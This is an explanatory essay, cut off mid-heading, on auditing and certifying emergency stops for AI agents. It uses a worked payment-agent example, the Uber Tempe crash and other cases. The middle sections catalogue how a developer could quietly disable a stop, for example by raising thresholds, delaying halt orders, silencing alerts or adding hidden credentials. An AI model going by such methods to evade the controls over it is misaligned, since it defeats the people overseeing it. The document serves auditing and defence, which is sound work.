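# Auditing and certifying the emergency stop of an AI agent when its developer might disable it

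## What an emergency stop is and what an audit of one has to establish

An emergency stop is a function that a person triggers to halt a system in an emergency, and it overrides the system's normal operation. The best known is the red button on a factory machine or beside an escalator. Some companies now fit a software version, which the press usually calls a "kill switch", to AI systems that can move money and alter records without a person approving each step. In September 2026, the governor of California asked a panel of experts to consider a shutoff alongside independent audits, without yet requiring one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

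An audit of an emergency stop is meant to establish whether the stop would work when someone needed it. The system's developer can interfere with the audit because it controls the software and most of the records, and it may have its own reasons to prefer that the stop never activates.

### Agents, stops and pauses

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, through software tools or machines, over many steps. An agent with access to a company's account and the wrong bank details for a supplier can send money to the wrong place, whereas a chatbot with the same details would only misinform its user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, counted a system as an agent only if it worked with little oversight, broke a high-level goal into steps (in practice, used tools at least three times without step-by-step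 instructions), changed things in its environment rather than only conversing, and coped with loosely specified tasks.

The model inside an agent only produces output. A separate program, which holds the passwords and connections, turns a request such as "pay this invoice" into a payment. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law deals with halting dangerous systems, concludes that because this program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a password or closing an account will halt it whatever the model produces.

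Suppose a company runs 2,000 copies of an agent that it bought from an outside developer. Each copy reads invoices, pays suppliers from the company's bank account and edits the supplier database. Staff can halt all 2,000 copies by pressing a red button on a dashboard. The developer has also built in a detector that halts a single copy when that copy does something suspicious, such as sending a large sum to an account number that somebody changed an hour ago. Such equipment is ordinary. The trade publication TechTarget describes both the dashboard button and the automatic halt (a "circuit breaker"), and one of its examples is a finance agent that routes transactions improperly and loses all its access until staff have investigated.

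ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops on machines, defines an emergency stop as a function that averts or reduces a hazard and is triggered by a single human action, such as a clerk pressing a red button. The function must be available at all times and must override everything else the machine does, without interfering with other protection such as fire suppression. Once someone has pressed the button, the machine must stay stopped until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not start it again. The standard also requires that people be able to press the button without first having to think through the consequences.

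An automatic stop is a halt that a detector triggers without human action. Examples are automatic emergency braking in a car and the stop triggered by the payment agent's detector. One reason to have an automatic stop is that people often don't press emergency buttons. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. A clerk responsible for noticing when one copy out of 2,000 goes wrong would have a much harder time seeing the problem than those riders did.

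In an ordinary pause, a clerk might hold one copy of the agent for ten minutes while she checks whether a supplier has sent the same invoice twice, then let it carry on. It does no great harm if the copy finishes its current payment first. The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes similar distinctions between ways of stopping a machine. A normal stop brings the machine safely to rest and then cuts the energy to its moving parts. An operational stop leaves the energy on, so the machine has to monitor and maintain its own standstill. An emergency stop has to halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, in every operating mode. An auditor needs these distinctions because a developer can present a pause control as an emergency stop. A control is only a pause if it waits for the current batch of payments to finish, or if the next scheduled job restarts the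 agent.

There is little evidence on how many AI agents have a stop. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. They found none for four agents that run autonomously, and on some business platforms the only choice was to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Their count combines pauses and stops. It relies on public information from the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers rather than tests, so some documented stops may not work and the count may have missed undocumented ones. Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and reports that no stop occurred in roughly 80% of them. In incidents involving agents where a stop was possible but absent, it was mostly the technical means that were missing. Two language models classified the incidents, which come from a public database, so the 80% figure describes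 reported failures rather than AI systems in general.

### The three parts of a stop

Any stop, manual or automatic, has a trigger (the button or sensor), logic that decides whether to stop and what to stop, and an acting part that does the physical or digital work of stopping. ISO makes the same division for machines, into input, processing and output elements. The emergency shutdown of a chemical plant likewise has sensors, a controller and valves.

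| Part | Chemical plant | Red button on the payment agent | Detector on the payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Pressure sensor | Button on the staff dashboard | Monitor that gives each payment a suspicion score |
| Logic | Controller that compares the pressure with a limit | Service that turns one press into a halt order for 2,000 copies | Rule that orders a halt above a certain score |
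| Acting part | Valve that shuts off the feed | Program that revokes every copy's access to the bank and the database | The same program, for one copy |

The three parts work in series, so the stop needs all of them. If each part works 99 times in 100, and their failures are independent, the whole stop works with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97 times in 100. If any part has no chance of working, the stop has none either, however good the other two parts are.

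A developer can disable the emergency stop at several points. It can stop sending payments to the monitor, which leaves the monitor nothing to score. It can leave the monitor running but raise the limit so high that no payment ever reaches it, or change one setting so that the rule writes to a log instead of ordering a halt. It can also leave the monitor and the rule alone and give each copy a second set of bank credentials that the revoking program has no record of. In that case the monitor flags the payment, the rule orders the halt, and the dashboard shows the copy as halted, but the money still goes out. The European Union's regulation requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command, and that requirement fits this last case.

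The location also determines whether the red button still works. Raising the detector's limit leaves the button working, but the second set of credentials disables both stops because they share an acting part. An auditor who presses the button and sees the payments stop therefore also learns something about the detector's acting part, but nothing about its monitor or its rule.

### Safety functions, safe states, audits and certificates

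Engineers call the button and the detector safety functions, meaning functions whose failure would raise the risk of harm. The feature that prints a monthly payment summary is not one, because a late summary doesn't make the company more likely to lose money to a wrong payee. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that specifies how reliably a safety function must work and how to show that it does. It began with machinery and process plants, and its methods are well developed, but most of them deal with broken parts and human error.

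An emergency stop also needs a defined safe state, which is the condition the system must reach after a stop in order to do no further harm. An escalator is safe once it stands still. A chemical plant has to be shut down in a set order, as Perez explains, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control and an abrupt halt can cause the very release the operators wanted to avoid. The payment agent is more like the plant. If a copy is halted after the bank transfer but before the database entry, the supplier has its money while the books show an unpaid invoice, which somebody may then pay again. Payments that the copies scheduled for tomorrow are already with the bank and will go out even if every copy has been halted. More generally, Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. An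 auditor needs a written definition of the safe state to tell whether a stop reached it.

An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, with a reported finding. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product or organisation meets a standard. An auditor might report that the red button cut off 1,990 of the 2,000 copies within five seconds, when the criterion required it to cut off all of them. A certificate states only that the standard was met, and customers who never see the findings rely on it, so it is only as reliable as the examination behind it.

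### When the evidence comes from the party under suspicion

Auditors ordinarily look for mistakes, such as crossed sensor wires, a test nobody ran or an update that broke something. They can assume that the developer wants the stop to work, and that its diagrams, logs and test records may be incomplete but were not written to mislead. An auditor of an AI agent's emergency stop cannot assume this. The developer wrote the stop, keeps the logs and chooses which version the auditor sees, and it may have disabled the stop.

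A developer has a commercial reason to weaken an emergency stop, because false stops, which fire when there is no hazard, interrupt customers' work. If each of the 2,000 copies makes 50 payments a day and the detector wrongly halts one payment in a thousand, there will be 100 false stops among 100,000 payments every day. Each one leaves a supplier waiting and a clerk looking into it, and the product looks broken to the customer. TechTarget warns buyers that kill switches can disrupt legitimate work. Better detection would be the proper fix, but raising the limit that triggers a stop is quicker. Uber had held back automatic braking for much the same reason in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

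*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, treats the difference between error and deception as a matter of degree and sets out four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies on information from the company, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out materially significant deception. The paper places the best current practice in AI at level one and says that levels three and four are not yet feasible. By that scale, no AI company can currently buy an audit that would rule out a deliberately disabled stop. A stop may be easier to audit than this suggests, because the proposal covers whole companies, with their models, computers and internal decisions, while a stop is much smaller and an auditor can trigger it and watch what happens. But triggering it once, on a system the developer has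 prepared, gives the auditor little assurance.

The auditor has to establish whether the emergency stop works, whether the tested system is the one in use, and whether anyone would find out if the system in use no longer matched the one tested.

To establish that the stop works, an auditor has to test the whole chain, from the button to the bank. This means pressing the button while payments are going out and checking at the bank's end that they cease, and also giving the detector suspicious payments and checking that the right copy of the agent halts. A dashboard that turns red when a clerk presses the button doesn't show that payments have stopped.

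A perfect result is of little use to the company if the developer submitted one version of the agent and supplied another. Even the same product can behave differently under test and in use. Volkswagen, in a case that Perez cites, programmed its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, so a passing result in the laboratory did not show how much the same car polluted on the road. In the payment agent, the difference could be a single setting in only some of the 2,000 copies.

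Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They have ordinary updates in mind, but a developer could also deliberately make the certificate out of date by raising the detector's limit after the auditor leaves. To make such changes traceable in machines, the European Union's regulation requires a machine to be able to show at any time which software it needs for safe operation, and to collect evidence of any intervention in that software or its configuration, legitimate or not. It also requires a log of safety software versions that covers five years after each upload. An agent that acts only on bank accounts and databases is not a machine under the regulation. Even if its developer kept an identical log, the developer could edit it unless each entry was copied to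 someone else as it was made.

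## Suppression: when a developer disables a stop on purpose

A developer suppresses a stop when it deliberately keeps the stop from firing, or from taking effect in time, even though the stop's stated conditions are met. The stated conditions are those the developer has told customers, auditors or regulators will trigger the stop. For the payment agent, the developer might have said that the detector halts any copy that sends more than $10,000 to an account changed within the past day, and that one press of the red button cuts all 2,000 copies off from the bank within five seconds.

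Under this definition, a developer can suppress a detector without intending to deceive anyone or causing harm. A developer that openly switches off a detector because it thinks the detector causes more trouble than it prevents has still suppressed it. This makes the auditor's job easier, because settings and change records can show what a developer did, while its motives are hard to prove.

### Faults, bypasses, tuning and defeat

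A fault can have the same effect as suppression without anyone having decided on it. For example, the second set of bank credentials that lets payments continue after a halt may exist because an engineer forgot to delete it after moving the agent to a new server, or because an engineer added it so that customers would never notice an interruption. The payments look the same at the bank either way, so to tell which happened, an auditor has to find out who created the credentials, when, and what that person wrote about them at the time. A fault can also turn into suppression. If the developer finds the leftover credentials in March and decides to keep them, it is reasonable to count the stop as suppressed from March onwards.

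A bypass is a temporary disabling that someone with authority approves and records, with other protection in place while it lasts. Functional safety standards have detailed rules for bypasses. The developer of the payment agent might switch the detector off for a weekend while it replaces a database, and hold every large payment until Monday. This is no longer a bypass if the developer lets large payments through while the detector is off, or never switches it back on.

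Tuning is harder to distinguish from suppression, because every detector needs a limit and developers have to adjust it as they learn. A developer who tunes honestly updates the stated conditions to match the new setting, and has evidence about both the dangerous cases it would miss and the false stops it would avoid. In suppression, the developer changes the setting but leaves the old description in place.

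In the standards, "defeat" means making a protective device ineffective, and the person who does it is usually the machine's user. A factory worker might tape down the switch on a safety guard. The equivalent for the payment agent is a clerk who writes a script that clears every halt as soon as it appears. The developer is normally the auditor's ally against users, but a company that builds on another's product can be both user and developer. In the Uber crash described below, Uber switched off a braking system that Volvo had designed. Volvo could regard Uber as a customer, but from a pedestrian's point of view Uber was the developer, because it decided what software drove the car. The same test makes sense for AI agents, where one company often supplies the model and another builds the agent around it.

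### Forms of suppression

Suppression can take at least six forms, and they differ in how easily an outsider would notice them.

| Form | Example on the payment agent | What still looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the function | An update leaves out the detector | Payments, the dashboard and the red button |
| Disabling it in one operating mode | The detector is off during the overnight batch | Every test that an auditor runs by day |
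| Raising the trigger threshold | The detector halts a copy at a suspicion score of 0.99 instead of 0.5 | The detector runs, and a blatant test case still sets it off |
| Inserting a delay | The halt order sits in a queue for ten minutes | The log contains the order, and the copy does halt eventually |
| Silencing the alert | The dashboard no longer displays suspicious payments | The red button works when somebody presses it |
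| Handing the task to a person | The detector emails a clerk instead of ordering a halt | The written procedure |

Silencing an alert belongs in the table, even though an alert isn't itself a stop, because a manual stop depends on a person to trigger it, and a clerk who doesn't know about a suspicious payment has no reason to press the button. Leaving the stop to a person counts as suppression only if the developer had promised an automatic one. A developer that has always described the detector as advice to the clerk has suppressed nothing, though its product may be less safe as a result.

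A developer can also combine these forms, as Uber did.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and computers. An Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Its timeline comes from the car's data.

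| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg; the software classed her as a vehicle that was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The software classed her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classed her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one |
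| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software again saw an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software saw a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began to withhold braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The withholding ended; an alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

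For the first 4.4 seconds, the software wrongly predicted where Herzberg was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, and Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from crosswalks. Uber knew that people crossed in such places, since it trained its operators to watch for them, and the Board criticised the company for failing to manage that risk. But this was a design weakness rather than suppression, because the software had not yet recognised anything that was supposed to trigger emergency braking.

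That changed at 1.2 seconds. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. Once the software recognised an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second the software was supposed to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, while the operator could take over. If braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the collision afterwards, the car would brake up to those limits. Otherwise, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

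A rough calculation shows how much these rules affected the impact speed. Judging by the speeds in the timeline, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. A car moving at speed v and braking steadily at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², that is about 27 metres, so the car could not have stopped in time within that limit. If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22), or about 8 m/s (18 mph), compared with the actual 39 mph. However, Uber also limited how fast braking could build up. The brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car would have hit her before then, at about 35 mph. Removing only the one-second delay would therefore have helped a little, and also removing the limit on how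 fast braking could build up would have helped much more. Uber later quadrupled that limit.

#### Two braking systems and two reasons

Uber had also disabled the car's factory-installed braking system, Volvo's City Safety, which could warn the driver of a collision and brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists. It worked whenever a person drove the car and switched off whenever Uber's software took over. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes how Volvo gave Uber the access it needed to automate this switch. Both companies told investigators that the two systems could not run together. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize competing commands.

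The reason for the delay in Uber's own software was different. NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published two months after the crash, gave Uber's explanation that its software did not perform emergency braking "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber later told investigators more specifically that false alarms might have caused unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Press reports tended to merge the two systems. For example, MIT Technology Review's *Uber's autonomous vehicle saw pedestrian six seconds before fatal accident* said Uber had disabled "its vehicle's emergency braking system" to reduce erratic behaviour. The worry about false stops explains the delay in Uber's software, but both companies said Volvo's system was disabled because of a technical conflict.

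Uber may also have raised a threshold. According to Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018), two anonymous sources at Uber told The Information that the company had "tuned" its emergency braking to react less to unidentified objects. The Board did not confirm this, but it found that the software treated unknown objects as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. This fits the claim but could equally have been an ordinary design choice.

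#### What Volvo's system would have done

Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

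These figures probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The system's pedestrian braking was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, which was roughly the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a standard 2017 XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or at least reduced its severity.

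#### The operator as the remaining stop

With one braking system off and the other delayed, Uber relied on the operator to stop the car. The Board found that she was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective supervision as contributing factors.

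Uber had made it more likely that this safeguard would fail. Its software did not alert the operator when it recognised the emergency, and the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. The Board noted that research consistently finds people very poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse at it as the automation fails less often.

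#### Where the two reports differ

The preliminary report put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and 43 mph; the final figures are 5.6 seconds and 44.3 mph. The recognition of the emergency changed from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds before impact, and the threshold for emergency braking from 6.5 to 7 m/s². The Board had warned that its early information might change, and it built the later timeline from a playback of sensor data that Uber supplied at its request. "About 6" is presumably 5.6 rounded up. The Board gave no reason for the other changes, but they hardly matter here because stopping in 22 metres would have required about 8.5 m/s², which exceeds both thresholds.

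According to the preliminary report, Uber's software did not perform emergency braking and was not designed to alert the operator. In the final report's account, the car could brake hard after a one-second delay if that would still prevent a collision, and an alarm sounded if it would not. The preliminary account, which came from Uber, describes fairly well what happened to Herzberg. But an auditor who tested the car only in emergencies that were still avoidable after the delay would have seen it brake, and might have concluded that the stop worked.

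#### Safety management and state oversight

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety without any experience in safety management. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection when it switched off Volvo's system without replacing all of that system's functions. The NTSB also found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had made the testing more dangerous.

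No authority outside the company had to approve any of this. Switching off Volvo's braking broke no federal standard, because federal standards did not require cars to have it. Arizona did not require an application or safety plan from companies that tested with an operator in the car, so Uber submitted none. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to submit their own safety assessments but did not require them or evaluate those it received. By the time of the final report it had received 16, while 62 developers held testing permits in California alone. The Board listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors in the crash. It recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona have experts review each company's plans before allowing tests.

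Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's braking switched on. It had solved the radar conflict within nine months by moving its own radars to another frequency, and had worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. It had also shortened the one-second delay in steps and then removed it, and reported no increase in false hard braking. That result is self-reported and comes from tests at no more than 25 mph, so it is weak evidence about a car travelling at 45 mph.

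### Tesla's 2021 recall

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new version of its "Full Self-Driving" beta software to a limited group of customers. The next morning, customers began to report false collision warnings and false emergency braking, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, the notice that Tesla filed with the regulator. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* traces the problem to cars waking from a low-power state, in which two chips lost communication with each other. The software then miscalculated the speed of nearby vehicles. The false braking was an unintended fault.

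Tesla's response bears on suppression. FenderBender's *Tesla Recalls 12K Units Over Software Error* relays NHTSA's account that Tesla uninstalled the faulty version and then released a corrected one. The recall covered 11,704 cars. Posky (2021), in *Tesla Fixes Full Self-Driving Beta Software Issue*, reported that 0.2% of them, or about two dozen, still lacked the fix on 29 October, so the episode lasted less than a week for nearly all the cars. According to Gizmodo, Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the false braking.

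Whether Tesla switched emergency braking off by uninstalling the faulty version depends on what the cars ran afterward. If they went back to older software with working emergency braking, Tesla suppressed nothing. If they had no automatic braking until the corrected version arrived, Tesla's action comes close to a bypass, because it was brief and on record. But a bypass also needs something else to provide protection in the meantime, and the only obvious candidate is the driver. The Tempe crash is a reason not to rely on drivers too readily, although a customer driving her own car has more reason to watch the road than an employee on her 74th lap of the same route.

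The recall also shows why false stops get attention sooner than missing ones. A car that brakes hard on an open road frightens its driver and may cause a rear-end collision, and Tesla received complaints within a day. If the update had silently disabled the braking instead, drivers would have had nothing to report until one of them needed it. In Uber's case, the public learned about the withheld braking only after a death.

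### Hard cases

Suppose the developer of the payment agent raises the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. A suspicion score has no fixed meaning, so we can't tell from the new threshold alone whether this is suppression. If the detector scores 900 of 1,000 fraudulent payments above 0.5 but only 200 above 0.99, the change lets through 700 payments that used to trigger a halt. That is suppression if customers still have a document promising the old performance. But if the developer also retrained the detector so that 890 of the 1,000 now score above 0.99, the change is harmless tuning.

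The developer could rewrite the document to match the new threshold and claim that the stop still fires whenever its stated conditions hold. To prevent this, the document should state the conditions in terms of the danger, such as a large payment to a recently changed account, and the developer should have to announce any change in advance with figures for missed cases. Reporting rules can also give a developer a reason to raise a threshold. California makes companies report how often their self-driving software disengages, and the NTSB noted the criticism that a company could improve its figures by making the software disengage less readily.

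A red button might work, but only ten minutes after someone presses it. If the 2,000 copies make 100,000 payments a day, spread evenly, about 700 more payments go out in that time. The definition of suppression includes stops that don't take effect in time because otherwise this delay wouldn't count. How long is too long depends on the hazard. Uber's delay was only one second, but it used up most of the 1.2 seconds that remained. Ten minutes might be acceptable for a chemical plant that has to shut down in a set order, provided the shutdown starts when someone presses the button. An auditor should insist that the developer state a time limit, because without one the developer can always claim that its stop was fast enough. If the ten minutes come from an overloaded server and nobody chose them, the delay is a fault, not suppression.

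Disabling a stop during internal testing can still endanger people. Uber's strongest defence is that its system was under development. The Board accepted that briefly withholding a planned manoeuvre in such a system "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because the system makes mistakes. But it concluded, unlike Uber, that a system expected to fail needs more layers of protection around it. Uber's own staff ran the test, but they ran it on a public road, where Herzberg was. The payment agent's detector acts as a safety function if the test copy is connected to a real bank account, whatever the developer calls the test. It doesn't if the copy uses a simulated bank with invented money, because switching it off then exposes nobody to harm. The definition is harder to apply to internal tests because a developer may not have promised anyone anything about them. The conditions then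 have to come from the developer's own safety plan or from the maker of the disabled part, as they did with Volvo's braking. If neither source provides any, the auditor should report that the stop has no stated conditions.

Finally, a developer might disable a stop openly and put a substitute in its place. Uber could say it did this with Volvo's braking, because Volvo knew and Uber had its own software and an operator to take over. But the substitutes were worse, because Uber's software braked less hard than the car could, and only to prevent a collision, while the operator had no timely warning and little supervision. A substitute has to deal with the same danger at least as quickly, and somebody has to have checked that it does. If the developer of the payment agent turned off the detector for a week, that could count as a bypass if a clerk approved every large payment before it left the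 bank, but not if the clerk just watched 2,000 copies of the agent on a dashboard. If the developer makes the clerk's approval permanent and it catches as many bad payments as the detector did, the developer has redesigned the stop, and its customers need a new description of what triggers it.

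## The case for switching a stop off, and its weak points

A developer can make a respectable case for switching off a detector: hazards are so rare that nearly every stop is false, false stops do harm, and another safeguard, usually a person, already covers the hazard. Uber's reasons for its one-second delay were similar. The case applies only to automatic stops, because a red button fires only when somebody presses it and so produces few false stops.

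### Nearly every stop is false

The payment agent's 2,000 copies make 100,000 payments a day. Suppose one of those payments is fraudulent, and the detector catches 95% of fraudulent payments but also halts 0.5% of good ones. On an average day it produces 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true stops and 99,999 × 0.005 ≈ 500 false ones, so a clerk who looks into a halt has about a 0.2% chance of finding a fraud.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that looks for intruders in computer systems, and concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. People tend to miss this because they judge a detector by how often it is right about a single case and forget how rare the hazard is. In the payment example, a perfect catch rate would only reduce the number of false stops per true stop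 from 526 to 500. To make half of all stops true, the developer would have to cut the false-stop rate from 0.5% to about 0.001%.

These assumed figures are close to those of a real detector. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which an AI model checks risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 17% of dangerous ones, though the second figure is rough because it comes from only 52 actions. If one action in 100,000 were dangerous, the check would wrongly block about 480 ordinary actions for each dangerous one it blocked.

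But whether the detector is worth having also depends on how much harm a false stop does and how much a correct one prevents. Suppose each false stop costs $10, counting the clerk's time and the supplier's annoyance, which comes to $5,000 a day. The detector prevents 0.95 frauds a day, so it pays for itself if the average fraud costs more than about $5,300, which is not a large sum for a supplier's invoice. If the hazard is a death, a much worse ratio would be acceptable. The developer may disagree, because somebody else often bears the loss when a stop is missing.

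### Three detectors instead of one

The developer can also reduce false stops without switching anything off. One established method is to install three detectors and halt a payment only if at least two flag it. Suppose each has the same error rates as before and their errors are independent. If each detector has a probability p = 0.005 of flagging a good payment, the chance that at least two do is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 7.5 in 100,000. Each detector flags a fraud with probability p = 0.95, so the same formula gives about a 99.3% chance of catching one. Both error rates improve because one detector can be wrong in either direction without changing the outcome.

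Requiring two out of two detectors to agree is cheaper, but it reduces only false alarms, not misses. Anthropic's check is similar. A fast filter wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examines only the flagged actions, which lowers false blocks to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

The calculation for three detectors depends heavily on their errors being independent. If all three read the same supplier database, a wrong account number in it will mislead them all. Engineers often describe this with a beta factor (β), the fraction of one detector's errors that come from a cause affecting all three detectors. The false-stop rate is then roughly βp + 3((1 − β)p)², and a similar sum gives the miss rate.

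| Arrangement | False stops per 100,000 payments | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 500 | 95% |
| Two of three, no shared errors | 7.5 | 99.3% |
| Two of three, 15% of errors shared | 80 | 98.7% |
| Two of three, half of errors shared | 250 | 97.3% |

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the equivalent for process plants, where a detector that trips falsely stays tripped until it is repaired. If each of three detectors trips falsely at a rate λ, the first false trip occurs at a rate 3λ. The plant stops only if one of the other two also trips during the repair time T, which has a probability of about 2λT. If a fraction β of false trips have a shared cause, the plant falsely stops at a rate of 6(1 − β)²λ²T + βλ. Suppose each detector trips falsely once in ten years, repairs take a day and β is 10%. Independent errors then stop the plant about once in 7,500 years,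 and shared causes once in 100 years. Ye notes that engineers can usually ignore the first term, which covers independent errors.

In practice, β may be larger than designers assume. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed a β of 15% for gas and fire detectors, compared with 7% in the industry's handbook. Their figures count failures to respond to a hazard, so β for false stops may differ.

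Detectors built on AI models may share far more of their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. Better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

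None of these studies tested detectors that stop an agent, so they don't give a value of β for the table. But they suggest that three AI models from three companies are a poor substitute for three independent detectors. The developer would probably do better with methods that have little in common, such as an AI model that reads the invoice, a fixed rule that compares the account number with earlier payments, and a check of the account holder's name at the bank.

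### The harm that false stops do

False stops can be dangerous as well as expensive. *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (Lundteigen and Rausand, 2008) lists lost production, stress on equipment and hazards while staff restore the system. Ye adds that every unnecessary restart is another chance for human error, and that operators who lose trust in a safety function may bypass it, sometimes permanently. This last point gives the developer its best argument. If clerks clear 500 halts a day without looking, the detector protects nobody, and switching it off at least ends the false claim that it does.

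Claude Code used to ask its users to approve risky actions, but according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had either used a mode that skips these prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for the commands that can do the most damage.

A vehicle stopped on the road can itself be a hazard. NHTSA has been investigating false automatic braking in certain Freightliner trucks since 2023. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that the agency had 18 complaints and that some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane.

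Waymo's driverless taxis caused trouble on a larger scale in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked Waymo's staff for confirmation first. The staff could not keep up with the requests, and cars stood still and blocked traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that this could be much worse in an earthquake or a fire. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told the San Mateo Daily Journal, in *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*, that the failure was in management rather than the cars' software, because the company could not help so many cars at once.

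Waymo responded with an update that would let its cars cross such junctions "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive reported. This may well have been the right decision, but an outsider can't tell from that phrase whether Waymo improved the cars' decisions or just made them less likely to stop.

These harms justify a limit on false stops, which is different from removing the stop. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety functions in process plants, requires a maximum false-stop rate for each function, although Ye says engineers often neglect this requirement. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of a US federal rule for new cars, includes a false-activation test with a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. The car must not brake by itself more than 0.25 g harder than manual braking would. The same rule forbids manufacturers,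 with narrow exceptions, from fitting a control that disables the automatic braking.

Cars do not have to meet that rule yet. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) says the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The proposal offers little support for switching off an AI agent's stop, because nearly all new cars already have automatic braking and would keep it while manufacturers work on the stricter version.

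### A person as the other safeguard

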